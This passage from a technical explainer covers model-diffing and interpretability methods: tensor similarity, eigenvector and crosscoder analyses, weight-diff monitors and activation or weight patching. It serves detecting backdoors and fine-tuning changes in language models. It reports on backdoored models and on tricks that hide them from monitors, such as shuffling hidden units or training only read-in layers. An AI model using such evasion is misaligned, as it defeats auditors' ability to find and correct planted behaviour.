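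They then compared saved copies of the network from all the stages. The slices for 9 formed two groups, one from the stages with 9 in the data and the other from the stages before 9 was introduced and the stage that removed it. The similarity between the groups was about zero, probably because a network that never sees a 9 learns to keep the score for 9 low on every image, which is a very different function from recognising 9s. When 9 was removed, almost all of the drop in similarity was in the slice for 9. The cosine similarity of the weights and CKA on the outputs showed the same change much more weakly.

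Measuring accuracy on nines would reveal this change without tensors. Slice similarity also found it, and the test is useful because the right answer is known.

In the same experiment, the team trained another network with a different random seed and a different subset of the images, and computed Δ by subtracting its tensor before learning 9 from its tensor afterwards. The similarity between this Δ and the saved copies of the original network fell when 9 was removed and rose again when 9 returned. A difference extracted from one training run can therefore be used to detect the same change in another. This works because both tensors refer to the same pixels and digits, whatever the hidden units are.

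The second test used the backdoor described earlier, in which a small black diamond makes the network answer "9". The table lists the tensor scores alongside the earlier ones. A higher score means a clearer separation between copies of the network from before and after the attack.

| Comparison | Contrast |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
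| Tensor similarity, slice for 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity separates the copies better than any other method that needs no knowledge of the attack. The 0.43 is not a fair comparison, because choosing the slice for 9 required knowing which digit the attacker targeted. An auditor could compute all ten slices and investigate the one that changed most, but the result might be harder to interpret. A senior author on the paper says the slice for 4 also changed, possibly because a 4 looks like a 9. A language model would have one slice for each of tens of thousands of tokens, and a backdoor that changes whole sentences would affect many slices.

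Even the right slice identifies only the output that changed, not the diamond or the weights that detect it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments demonstrate detecting changes more thoroughly than attributing them to the components that cause them.

### Eigenvectors of a bilinear layer

To get from an output to the input patterns behind it, we need to decompose its slice. For a single bilinear layer, the symmetrised slice is a symmetric matrix Q, and Pearce and colleagues break it into eigenvectors. These are perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each with a number λ called its eigenvalue, such that

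xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Each term measures how well the input matches a pattern, squares the match, and adds or subtracts the result. No term multiplies one pattern by another, so each term can be studied separately. Keeping only the terms with the eigenvalues largest in absolute value gives the best approximation to Q with that number of terms.

In a classifier of handwritten digits, most of the 512 eigenvalues for the digit 5 were close to zero. The two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues matched the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, at slightly different heights. The next two matched the bottom of the 5. The eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues were harder to interpret but mostly matched strokes that a 5 should not have, such as an upward curve at the top right. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%.

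A stricter test came from a public interpretability challenge to work out the rule a network had learned. The network had to answer "true" if an image resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the task and decomposed its score for "true" minus its score for "false". One eigenvalue was 0.19, and the others were no larger than 0.04 in magnitude. The leading eigenvector computed exactly the required similarity, and squaring the result made the negative image count as a match too. This analysis needed no data, while an earlier solution of the original challenge had relied on the dataset and a hint. But the method does not work on the original network, which was not bilinear.

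Their language example is a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on simple stories. They used sparse autoencoders to find a latent that makes positive words more likely after a negation such as "not", and decomposed the slice for that latent. Two eigenvalues stood out, 0.62 and −0.66. Two nearly opposite eigenvalues can work as an AND gate. If a is the strength of the negation and b the strength of a prediction that a negative word comes next, then

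(a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab

which is zero unless both are present. When the latent was active, the two eigenvectors alone gave values that had a correlation of 0.76 with its actual activation. Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this circuit. However, in three bilinear transformers of different sizes, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most latents, so a small number of important directions seems to be common.

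In the earlier example, the matrix for g has the eigenvalue 1 twice, so the choice of eigenvectors is arbitrary and both versions of g in the table are valid eigendecompositions. The matrix for Δ has eigenvalues 1 and 0, and the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 is x₂. Decomposing Δ directly therefore puts the whole difference on x₂ however the weights of g are arranged, which makes it safer than decomposing the two networks and comparing the pieces. For the backdoored classifier, the eigenvectors of Δ's slice for 9 would be images, and one of them might show the diamond.

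This still requires choosing an output. When no output has been chosen, Pearce and colleagues flatten the tensor into a matrix, with a row for each output and a column for each pair of inputs, and apply the singular value decomposition (SVD). This gives a ranked list of output directions, each with its own matrix of input pairs, which can be decomposed into eigenvectors. Applied to Δ, the SVD would show which outputs changed together, without having to guess that 9 was the target.

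The main weakness is that eigenvectors must be perpendicular, but useful patterns often overlap. Suppose a network sums the squared dot products of its input with two unit-length stroke patterns whose cosine similarity is 0.8. The eigenvectors are the sum and difference of the two patterns, with eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, and neither is one of the original patterns. Pearce and colleagues expect this to limit the method when many eigenvalues are large, and they do not guarantee that any eigenvector has a single meaning.

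### Ranking directions in a deep network

In a deep network, the hidden values between two layers have no fixed coordinates. Multiplying them by any invertible matrix has no effect on the output if the next layer undoes the multiplication. Attribution to these values is therefore arbitrary until someone fixes the coordinates, and Dooms and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. **Orthogonalisation.** Working from the bottom up, rewrite each layer so that its outputs are perpendicular and of equal size as polynomials, and move whatever is left over into the next layer.
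2. **Diagonalisation.** Working from the top down, find how much each direction between two layers contributes to the size of the whole network's tensor, and rotate the coordinates so that the directions are in order of importance.
3. **Truncation.** Discard the directions that contribute least.

The first two steps leave the function unchanged. In a three-layer classifier of house-number digits, truncation could then remove about 70% of the dimensions without reducing accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop. Applying SVD to one layer at a time missed most of this structure. By a measure of how many directions contribute substantially, SVD left 83 to 229 dimensions at each point in the network, while the new method left 2 to 13. A direction may look important within its own layer even if the layers above hardly use it.

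The simplification was uneven across layers. In the lower two layers, about 90% of the size of the interaction tables came from products with the constant 1, so these layers mostly added patterns rather than multiplying them. The top layer was denser and combined many patterns at once. The senior author quoted above says the connections between layers are generally dense in this form, which makes later features hard to understand in terms of earlier ones.

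Truncation could also cause an auditor to miss a backdoor, because it ranks directions by their contribution to the whole tensor, and a backdoor that contributes little may be in the discarded 70%. Applying the method to Δ should avoid this, because it would rank directions by their contribution to the difference. However, the combined network is twice as wide, and the running time grows with the fourth power of the width, so this would take about 16 times as long as analyzing one network.

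### Choosing a decomposition

Other decompositions drop the requirement that directions be perpendicular, or group several directions into one component. The table compares the main options.

| Decomposition | What it makes sparse | What it leaves dense |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvectors of one slice | Interactions: no products between different patterns | Each pattern can involve every input |
| CP (canonical polyadic): a sum of terms, each with one output direction and two input directions | Interactions between terms | Each direction, and often the list of terms |
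| Tucker: a few shared directions and a small core table that combines them | The number of directions | The core, in which everything can interact |
| Block-term: a sum of small Tucker decompositions | Interactions between blocks | The core inside each block |
| Three-step form for deep networks | The number of directions between layers | Connections between layers, especially at the top |

A bilinear layer is already in CP form, with one term for each hidden unit. CP is appealing because the decomposition can be unique. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) gives Kruskal's standard condition for uniqueness. For a sum of R terms, the output directions form the columns of one matrix, and the two sets of input directions form the columns of two more. For each matrix, k is the largest number such that any k columns are linearly independent. If the three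 values of k add up to at least 2R + 2, the terms are unique apart from their order and scale.

The function g alone fails this test, which is why it has two versions. If we add a second output that computes x₁² + 2x₂², the k values are 2, 2 and 2. These add up to the required 6, so only x₁² and x₂² can serve as the two terms for both outputs. Adding outputs can therefore make the terms unique when one output does not.

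Larger layers usually have too many hidden units to meet the condition. The digit classifier in the backdoor experiment has 256 hidden units, 128 inputs to its bilinear layer and 10 outputs, so its k values add up to at most 266, while the condition requires 514. Its decomposition into hidden units may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Finding a shorter CP form is also difficult. Tarasov and colleagues note that computing the smallest possible number of terms is NP-hard, that a best approximation with a given number of terms may not exist, and that fitting can be unstable.

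Tucker decompositions are easier to compute but never unique, because any invertible change to the directions can be undone by a matching change to the core tensor. They can identify the subspace in which a change took place, but the share of the change attributed to each direction within that subspace is arbitrary.

Block-term decompositions are a compromise. If we treat x₁ and x₂ in the example as one block, the share of g is 1 + 3 = 4 in the first version and 2 + 2 = 4 in the second. The attribution no longer depends on how g is written, but it no longer singles out x₂. The senior author on the tensor similarity paper prefers blocks with one output direction and several input directions, since parts that write to the same direction probably belong together. He also says he has struggled to find a decomposition with meaningful components.

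Evidence from language models also suggests that subspaces are more stable than individual directions. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, trained autoencoders whose latents are quadratic functions of a model's activations. Some used a single squared direction for each latent and others combined several. The designs recovered the same input subspace but learned different latents within it. Latents that combined several directions reconstructed the activations more accurately. The study decomposed activations, not weights, so it supports block-like components only indirectly.

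If several decompositions describe the same function, one can choose the shortest. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) proposes restructuring a network into simpler parts without altering its function, and derives a condition under which a more compressed network also has a more concise explanation. In the example, x₁ and x₂ take one nonzero weight each, while x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ take two each, so the shorter description puts the difference on x₂. But this count depends on the choice of axes. Pixels are a natural choice for images, but a single coordinate of a transformer's residual stream often has no clear meaning, so a description that is short in those coordinates may be no easier to understand.

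## Locating a change in the weights and layers of ordinary transformers

Ordinary transformers have no finite table of coefficients to subtract, but subtracting their raw weights can be informative if one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's finished weights, so each unit keeps roughly the same function, and the residual stream represents the same information in roughly the same directions. Separately trained networks start from different random weights, so subtracting their weights mostly measures how their units happen to be ordered.

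An attacker can deliberately shuffle a model's hidden units to defeat methods that compare weights, without changing the model's outputs. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted backdoors in a model with four billion parameters and found that shuffling hid them from these methods. Suppose that fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by 1% of its size. If the matrix's columns are roughly perpendicular, moving every column to a new place changes the matrix by about 141% of its size, which hides the 1% change.

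The methods below all depend on the shared coordinates when used to compare two models. They run roughly from the least compute to the most.

### Subtracting the weights

Let ΔW be a weight matrix in the fine-tuned model minus the same matrix in the base model. If both matrices receive the same activation a, their outputs differ by ΔW·a. The singular value decomposition splits this difference into

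ΔW·a = σ₁(v₁ · a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · a)u₂ + …

Each term measures how far the activation points along an input direction v, multiplies the result by the singular value σ, and adds that much of an output direction u. Finding these directions requires no data and produces a list of them for every matrix, ranked from the largest σ to the smallest.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) turned these lists into a monitor for unknown backdoors. The monitor uses the top 20 output directions from each of the two matrices per layer that write to the residual stream, one in attention and one in the MLP. While the model runs on ordinary prompts, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine between each direction and the activations. It flags any prompt that produces a cosine outside a direction's recorded range, then widens the range to include that value.

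This design makes false alarms rarer as the number of prompts grows. For any one direction, the latest of n similar prompts has about a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% after about 256,000 prompts.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and training method, all of which made a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger appeared. In eight of them, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered completions, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary prompts. In the ninth it flagged 67%, a result the paper omits from its headline range of 93% to 100%. The triggers in that case included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary prompts, so the monitor's recorded ranges were probably already wide.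 The monitor did much better in a repeat with different trigger words. For models trained to forget a topic, it flagged between 36% and 95% of completions about that topic.

Changing a model's activations along these directions can also change its behaviour. In a model trained to forget hazardous biology, doing so restored 77% of the original score on a test of the subject.

However, a large singular value only means that the weights changed a lot. The term σ(v · a)u is zero if no activation has a component along v, and u may have no effect on later layers. A small change can also matter more than a large one. In one poisoned model, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it ranked only twelfth by singular value in its matrix.

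The number of directions related to a behaviour does not reliably predict how often a model shows it either. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had a language model describe what activated each direction. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, Llama had two and OLMo had one. On prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen also used them most often, in 50% of its answers. But Llama used them in only 6%, compared with 26% for OLMo, which had fewer emoji directions. This kind of audit also needs text that triggers the behaviour. If none of the million conversations triggers it, the auditor may have the right direction and never find out what it is for.

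It is also hard to tell a backdoor apart from the rest of the fine-tuning. Petrowitsch and colleagues, who decode weight directions into words instead of monitoring them, trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one test, the trigger appeared just as strongly in the control model's decoded weights, so the supposed detection only showed that the model had seen the trigger in training. They also hid backdoors by training only the layers that read from the residual stream, which leaves ΔW at zero for the matrices that write to it.

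### Moving activations between models

Because the two models' coordinates match, researchers can run both on the same prompt, copy some activations from one into the other, and measure how much of the new behaviour transfers. This gives a score for each layer, attention head or token position. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method as cross-model activation patching.

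Prakash and colleagues tested language models on keeping track of objects in boxes. After reading that the apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q and so on, the model had to complete "Box F contains the". Llama-7B got 66% right, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%. The researchers traced the base model's ability to 72 attention heads, the parallel units within attention layers that move information between tokens. Some of these heads pass along the position of the right object, and others, closer to the output, fetch the object at that position. Copying outputs from either fine-tuned model's fetching heads into the base model raised its accuracy to the full fine-tuned level. Doing the same with the heads that pass along the position also helped substantially.

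This shows that the improvement is present in the outputs of the fetching heads, and that the rest of the base model can use it. It does not show that training changed those heads, because they come late in the process and so also carry any improvement made earlier. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes partly from extra heads that the fine-tuned models had come to use.

Copying a layer's entire hidden state between models makes it harder to tell which layer is responsible for a change. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) replaces one layer's hidden states in a base or preference-tuned model with the other model's, and measures how the log-probability of a preferred answer changes relative to that of a rejected one. If a patch replaces the residual stream at every token position, the result is equivalent to running the source model up to that layer and the patched model from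 there on. A large effect at layer 20 could therefore come entirely from layer 3. Only the increase in the effect from one layer to the next is evidence about a particular layer.

One can also copy only some directions of an activation, such as the latents of a crosscoder. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying the 16 directions along which two models differed most, at one layer, recovered 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Copying the Fourier planes, which are pairs of directions associated with periodic patterns, raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Patching is therefore a good way to test a guess about where a change is, since even a plausible guess can be wrong.

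Patching can also create behaviour that neither model has. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped activations between the base version of OLMo 2, which scored −0.12 on the study's measure, and the fine-tuned version, which scored −0.50. Copying the fine-tuned model's activations at the token positions after a text moved the base model's score to −0.50 at layer 12, but to −0.59 at layer 14, beyond the fine-tuned model's score. The receiving model's later layers were not trained on this mix of activations, so a strong effect may partly come from the mismatch. Below layer 12, the difference was also spread over many token positions, and activations from the instruction before the text transferred about as much of it as those after the text.

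When several parts share an effect, testing them one at a time can give the wrong answer, so it is worth patching in both directions between the base and fine-tuned models. Suppose a behaviour appears when a signal reaches 1, and fine-tuning makes two layers add 0.6 each to that signal. Copying either contribution into the base model does not produce the behaviour, but removing either from the fine-tuned model stops it. If each layer adds 1.2, copying either contribution produces the behaviour, but removing either does not stop it.

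In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) did this for the KV cache, the stored key and value vectors through which attention uses earlier tokens. They fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks using LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a small number of directions. They then had each original model and its fine-tuned version generate text from the other's cache. The table shows the general pattern.

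| Behaviour | Does the fine-tuned cache produce it in the base model? | Does the base cache remove it from the fine-tuned model? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German, refusing harmless requests, flattery, broadly harmful advice after narrow training | Yes | Yes |
| Step-by-step reasoning (Llama) | Yes | No |
| Broadly harmful advice, when the patch leaves out the last prompt token (Qwen) | No | Yes |
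| Extracting data as JSON, parsing commands, converting spelling to sounds | Mostly no | Mostly no |

Habits and dispositions mostly transferred to the base model when it used the fine-tuned model's cache, but skills mostly did not. The transfer was not always complete: after one Qwen model was trained on bad medical advice, it gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, and the base model using its cache did so 4.8% of the time.

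Most of the effect came from a few positions, including the chat template's formatting tokens and the last token of the prompt. These tokens were identical in every training example, so fine-tuning may have encoded the behaviour at those positions, much like adding a steering vector. But models trained with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning relied less on the cache. When the fine-tuned model parsed commands using a cache taken entirely from the base model, 17–41% of its completions became repetitive loops, so a hybrid may lose a skill in this test just because it is damaged.

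### Moving weights between models

Copying weights instead of activations tests more directly where training stored a change. Grafting, the method of Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, builds a new model with weights

θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_fine-tuned + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_base

where the mask γ is 1 for every weight taken from the fine-tuned model and 0 for the rest. A short optimisation looks for a small mask that keeps performance on the task high. The user gets a list of weights and a working model that contains only those changes.

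RoBERTa-base has over 80 million weights, but masks of fewer than 8,500 weights were enough for the grafted models to keep at least 95% of the fine-tuned score on every task with the larger training sets. On a sentiment test, the grafted models scored 92.4%, against 92.3% for full fine-tuning. Choosing the weights that had changed most worked much worse for masks this small, which is direct evidence against ranking changes by size.

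A successful graft shows that a small set of changes is sufficient for the task, but not that the fine-tuned model depends on them. Choosing 8,500 weights out of 80 million to do well on a task is itself a kind of training, so the search might find a combination that does the task differently from the fine-tuned model. The grafted models did not behave exactly like the fine-tuned ones. On single-sentence tasks, the two gave the same answer about 95% of the time, and the grafted models' confidence matched their accuracy much better.

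The search also needs examples of the behaviour, so it can't discover a behaviour nobody has thought of. Earlier results used plain gradient descent, but when Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned with AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, they found small masks that worked well only if they also penalised the total movement of the weights during fine-tuning. So the change may be confined to a few weights only when the training method encourages that.

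In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron at a time from a fine-tuned model into its base model. Their example is instruction following. A single next-token probability is a poor measure of success at this task, so they use a target direction, which is the average difference between the fine-tuned model's activations with and without an instruction. A component's score is the share of the gap between the two models along this direction that closes when they copy its weights. Testing every neuron this way would be too slow, so they estimate most scores from gradients, by multiplying each weight's change by the target's sensitivity to that weight and adding up the products.

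They then compare these scores with the results of moving activations. Early components appear to contain the changes that create the instruction signal. Attention heads in the middle layers collect and route it, and later components turn it into text. If they had only moved activations, they might have attributed a change in the early components to the middle heads. Scoring components individually still misses changes that only work together. The scores also measure how well an internal direction is recovered, which may not capture everything about following instructions.

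### Learning a correction to the MLPs

Even a correct list of changed weights says little about what the changes compute. Transcoder adapters, introduced by Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, replace the change in each MLP with a sparse network that is easier to read. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what a layer computes instead of rewriting its activations. The adapter T learns only the difference:

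MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_fine-tuned(x)

Hu and colleagues keep the fine-tuned model's attention layers and embeddings, put the base model's MLPs back in, and train an adapter alongside each MLP. They train the adapters to match the fine-tuned model's outputs and its activations at every layer. They also feed activations from each model through the remaining layers of the other, so that later adapters can't compensate for an earlier one's errors. A penalty keeps most features inactive on any given token. The result is a dictionary of features that describe new computation, and a model that can run with any of them switched off.

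The test compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The two models differed in their most likely next token 39.2% of the time. Giving the base model the fine-tuned model's attention and embeddings reduced this to 28.5%, and adding the adapters reduced it to between 9.2% and 13.6%, depending on how many features could be active. The adapters also reproduced the fine-tuned model's long answers and typically 50–90% of its accuracy gains.

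A language model sorted a sample of 7,000 features and judged that only 8.6% were directly related to reasoning, while 37% responded to technical content and 48% looked like ordinary language features. This suggests that much of the fine-tuning added or adjusted subject knowledge, although these counts don't measure how much each feature matters.

Hu and colleagues studied the fine-tuned model's habit of writing "wait" and reconsidering, and traced it to 5,623 of about 229,000 features. Most of these promote words such as "wait" or "hmm", and 811 respond to formatting tokens in the prompt. Removing both groups cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 uses per thousand tokens and more than halved the length of the answers. Accuracy did not change on three of four tests, and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth. Adding the features is a more informative test, because removing features that promote "wait" was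 always likely to reduce its use. In the model with base MLPs and no adapter, adding the formatting features alone gave 0.2 uses per thousand tokens, the word features alone gave 1.5, and both together gave 8.2. Formatting tokens seem to help switch on a fine-tuned habit here, as with the KV cache.

In the example they traced in detail, the model wrote "wait" just after reaching the correct answer, 70. They found no features involved in checking the answer or doubting it. This is a surprising claim about behaviour that a reader can understand and test, so localisation comes close to explanation here.

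The adapters do not explain changes to attention and embeddings. The hybrid without adapters shows that those changes alone do not produce long reasoning, but it does not show that the MLP changes alone would. The features also belong to a newly trained network, and another network might reproduce the same correction with different features. When Hu and colleagues tried to suppress the "wait" features in the real fine-tuned model at full strength, the text became incoherent. At half strength, the answers became shorter and slightly less accurate, which supports the account but is weaker than the result inside the adapter.

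### Decomposing the parameters

Parameter decomposition analyzes the original network instead of substituting a new one. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) treats all the weights of a network as one long vector and divides it into components. A component can include weights from many layers, so it could capture a change spread across several layers. Training has three aims: the components should add up to the original weights, as few of them as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's output on any given input, and each should be simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with a small error.

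*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It reduced the computation needed by dividing each matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which reads a single direction and writes a single direction. It also used a much stricter test of which pieces are needed. Suppose one piece adds 10 to an output and another subtracts 10. Removing only one changes the output by 10, but removing both changes nothing, so both would pass as irrelevant in a test that removes all apparently unused pieces together. The training therefore searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal does the most damage, and adjusts the decomposition until such removals do little damage.

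The user gets pieces of the network's own weights and, for each input, an estimate of which ones matter. Bushnaq and colleagues used this to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, which is good evidence that some of the pieces are described correctly.

Neither paper uses the method to compare two models. It could be adapted to do so by decomposing the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, keeping the base model fixed. Removing every piece of this difference would then give back the base model. For each prompt, the method would search for the few pieces needed to reproduce the fine-tuned model's output. This would be like grafting with a different mask for each prompt, but without treating each weight as a separate unit.

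It might suit a narrow backdoor, since ordinary prompts would use none of the backdoor's pieces and triggered prompts would use several. But the training would have to include triggered prompts, because otherwise nothing would separate those pieces from the rest of the change. The models in the reasoning and backdoor experiments above are also around 60 to 100 times larger than the largest network decomposed in either paper.

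## Finding changed features after fine-tuning with crosscoders

Dictionary methods look for changes in a model's latents instead of its weights or layers. The hard part is matching the latents of two models, because two SAEs trained separately can divide up the same information in different ways. This makes it hard to tell whether a difference comes from the models or from the dictionaries.

In stage-wise diffing, Bricken and colleagues deal with this by retraining a single dictionary. They start with an SAE for the base model, continue training it on the fine-tuned model and the fine-tuning data, and measure how far each latent's direction has rotated. They introduce the new model and the new data in both orders, which helps separate changes in the model from changes in the data. The number of latents is fixed, so a feature that fine-tuning created has to replace an old one.

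A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary for both models at the same time. Each latent can belong to both models or to only one.

### One set of strengths, two sets of directions

Let h_base and h_chat be the activations of a base model and its chat version (the same model after fine-tuning on conversations) at the same layer and the same token. The crosscoder computes one strength f for each latent, using both activations:

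f = ReLU(p · h_base + q · h_chat + b)

where p, q and b are learned separately for each latent. It then reconstructs the two activations from the same strengths but with different directions:

ĥ_base = Σ f·d_base + c_base

ĥ_chat = Σ f·d_chat + c_chat

The sums run over all latents, and c_base and c_chat are constants. The original version, from Lindsey and colleagues, trains all of this to minimise

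½‖h_base − ĥ_base‖ + ½‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖ + μ Σ f·(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is an L1 penalty, which adds up each latent's strength times the total length of its two directions. The coefficient μ sets the penalty's weight.

If both models represent a concept, its latent needs a long direction in each of them. If only the chat model does, a base direction would add to the error and to the penalty, so training should shrink it to zero. Lindsey and colleagues therefore sort latents by their relative decoder norm, which compares the two lengths:

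Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

This is 0 if the latent has no chat direction, 0.5 if the two directions are equally long, and 1 if it has no base direction. The usual cut-offs are 0.1 and below for base-only latents, 0.4 to 0.6 for shared ones, and 0.9 and above for chat-only ones. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

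### How the L1 penalty produces false chat-only latents

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder like this with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its chat version. They used the relative decoder norm to classify 53,569 latents as shared, 1,437 as base-only and 3,176 as chat-only. About two thirds of the chat-only latents were clearly present in the base model too, so that group is not a reliable list of what chat training added. The L1 penalty can cause this misclassification in two ways.

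The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose that a concept has length 1.5 in the chat model's activations and 0.5 in the base model's, and that its latent has strength 1. If we square the errors to simplify the arithmetic and set μ = 0.5, the best direction for a concept of length a has the length d that minimises ½(a − d)² + 0.5d, which is d = a − 0.5. The penalty therefore shortens both directions by 0.5, leaving the chat direction with length 1 and the base direction with length 0, and Δ rises from 0.83 to 1. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but it is now part of the reconstruction error.

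The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses two latents for one concept. If the concept has length 1 in both models, a single shared latent with strength 1 adds μ(1 + 1) to the loss. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent with the same strength add μ·1 + μ·1 and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favor the shared latent.

Decoupling can even reduce the number of latents a crosscoder needs. Suppose both models use the same direction for politeness, but on partly different texts. An accurate dictionary would need three latents: one for texts where both models use the direction, one for texts where only the base model does, and one for texts where only the chat model does. The crosscoder can get the same loss with one latent per model, which frees the third for something else. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only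 latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs were mostly active in different contexts, so the two models seem to represent some concepts in the same way but use them on different texts.

Both problems depend on the penalty adding the two lengths separately. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end would penalize √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²) instead. In the decoupling example, the penalty would be 1.41μ for a shared latent and 2μ for the pair of latents, so training would favor the shared one. In the shrinkage example, the penalty would shorten both directions in proportion. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up to the original crosscoder work that tried this joint length and found no model-exclusive latents. The number of exclusive latents therefore depends on a choice in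 the training loss as well as on the models, though this doesn't mean that every exclusive latent is false.

### Latent scaling

To find the false latents, Minder and colleagues ask how well a latent's chat direction helps to explain the base model's activations. They call the test latent scaling. For each latent, they look for the multiple β that brings its contribution closest to a set of target activations y:

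β = argmin Σᵢ ‖β·fᵢ·d_chat − yᵢ‖²

where i runs over tokens. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and its solution is

β = Σᵢ fᵢ(yᵢ · d_chat) / (‖d_chat‖² Σᵢ fᵢ²)

The ratio ν = β_base / β_chat compares the β computed with the base model's activations as targets to the β computed with the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally.

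For example, take a latent with a chat direction of length 1, no base direction, and three tokens on which it is active.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the latent | 1 | 2 | 2 | |
| Chat activation along the direction | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9/9 = 1 |
| Base activation along the direction | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 |

The relative decoder norm is 1, so the latent counts as chat-only. But ν is 0.56, because the base model contains the concept at full strength on two of the three tokens.

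The ratio doesn't distinguish shrinkage from decoupling. To tell them apart, Minder and colleagues split each model's activation into the part the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses (the error), and compute a ratio for each. For the error ratio, they leave the latent itself out of the reconstruction, so its own contribution counts as missed. If other latents supply the 1 and 2 in the bottom row, the reconstruction ratio is 0.56 and the error ratio is 0, which indicates decoupling. If no latent supplies them, the reconstruction ratio is 0 and the error ratio is 0.56, which indicates shrinkage. The team accepts a latent as chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2.

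These cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. A latent specific to the chat model can also have a ratio above 0, because its direction may overlap with the directions of other concepts in the base model.

### Replacing the penalty with a budget

BatchTopK training fixes this by limiting the number of active latents directly. The crosscoder processes a batch of n tokens, multiplies each latent's strength on each token by the total length of its two directions, and keeps only the n × k largest results. With k = 100, a token gets 100 active latents on average, though a complicated token can get more and a simple one fewer. Training doesn't penalize length, so nothing pushes a short base direction to zero. It now discourages decoupling, because a pair of latents uses two of the n × k places and a shared latent uses one.

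Minder and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on five pairs of models. The table shows how many latents the relative decoder norm assigned only to the fine-tuned model, and how many of those assignments were false, meaning that latent scaling gave a ratio above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1 penalty | False | BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
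| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, further trained on medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further trained with reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK removes nearly all the false latents. It also seems to find more true ones, even though its lists are shorter. On the Gemma chat model, 301 latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder had a ratio below 0.2, compared with 13 from the L1 crosscoder. Below 0.4, the numbers were 979 and 201. Many of these latents have a relative decoder norm under 0.9, so the usual cut-off alone will miss them.

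The last two rows are less encouraging. Further training on medical text or on reasoning presumably changed something, but the BatchTopK crosscoder assigned no latents to either fine-tuned model alone. Latent scaling found 13 latents with a ratio below 0.2 for the medical model and none for the reasoning model.

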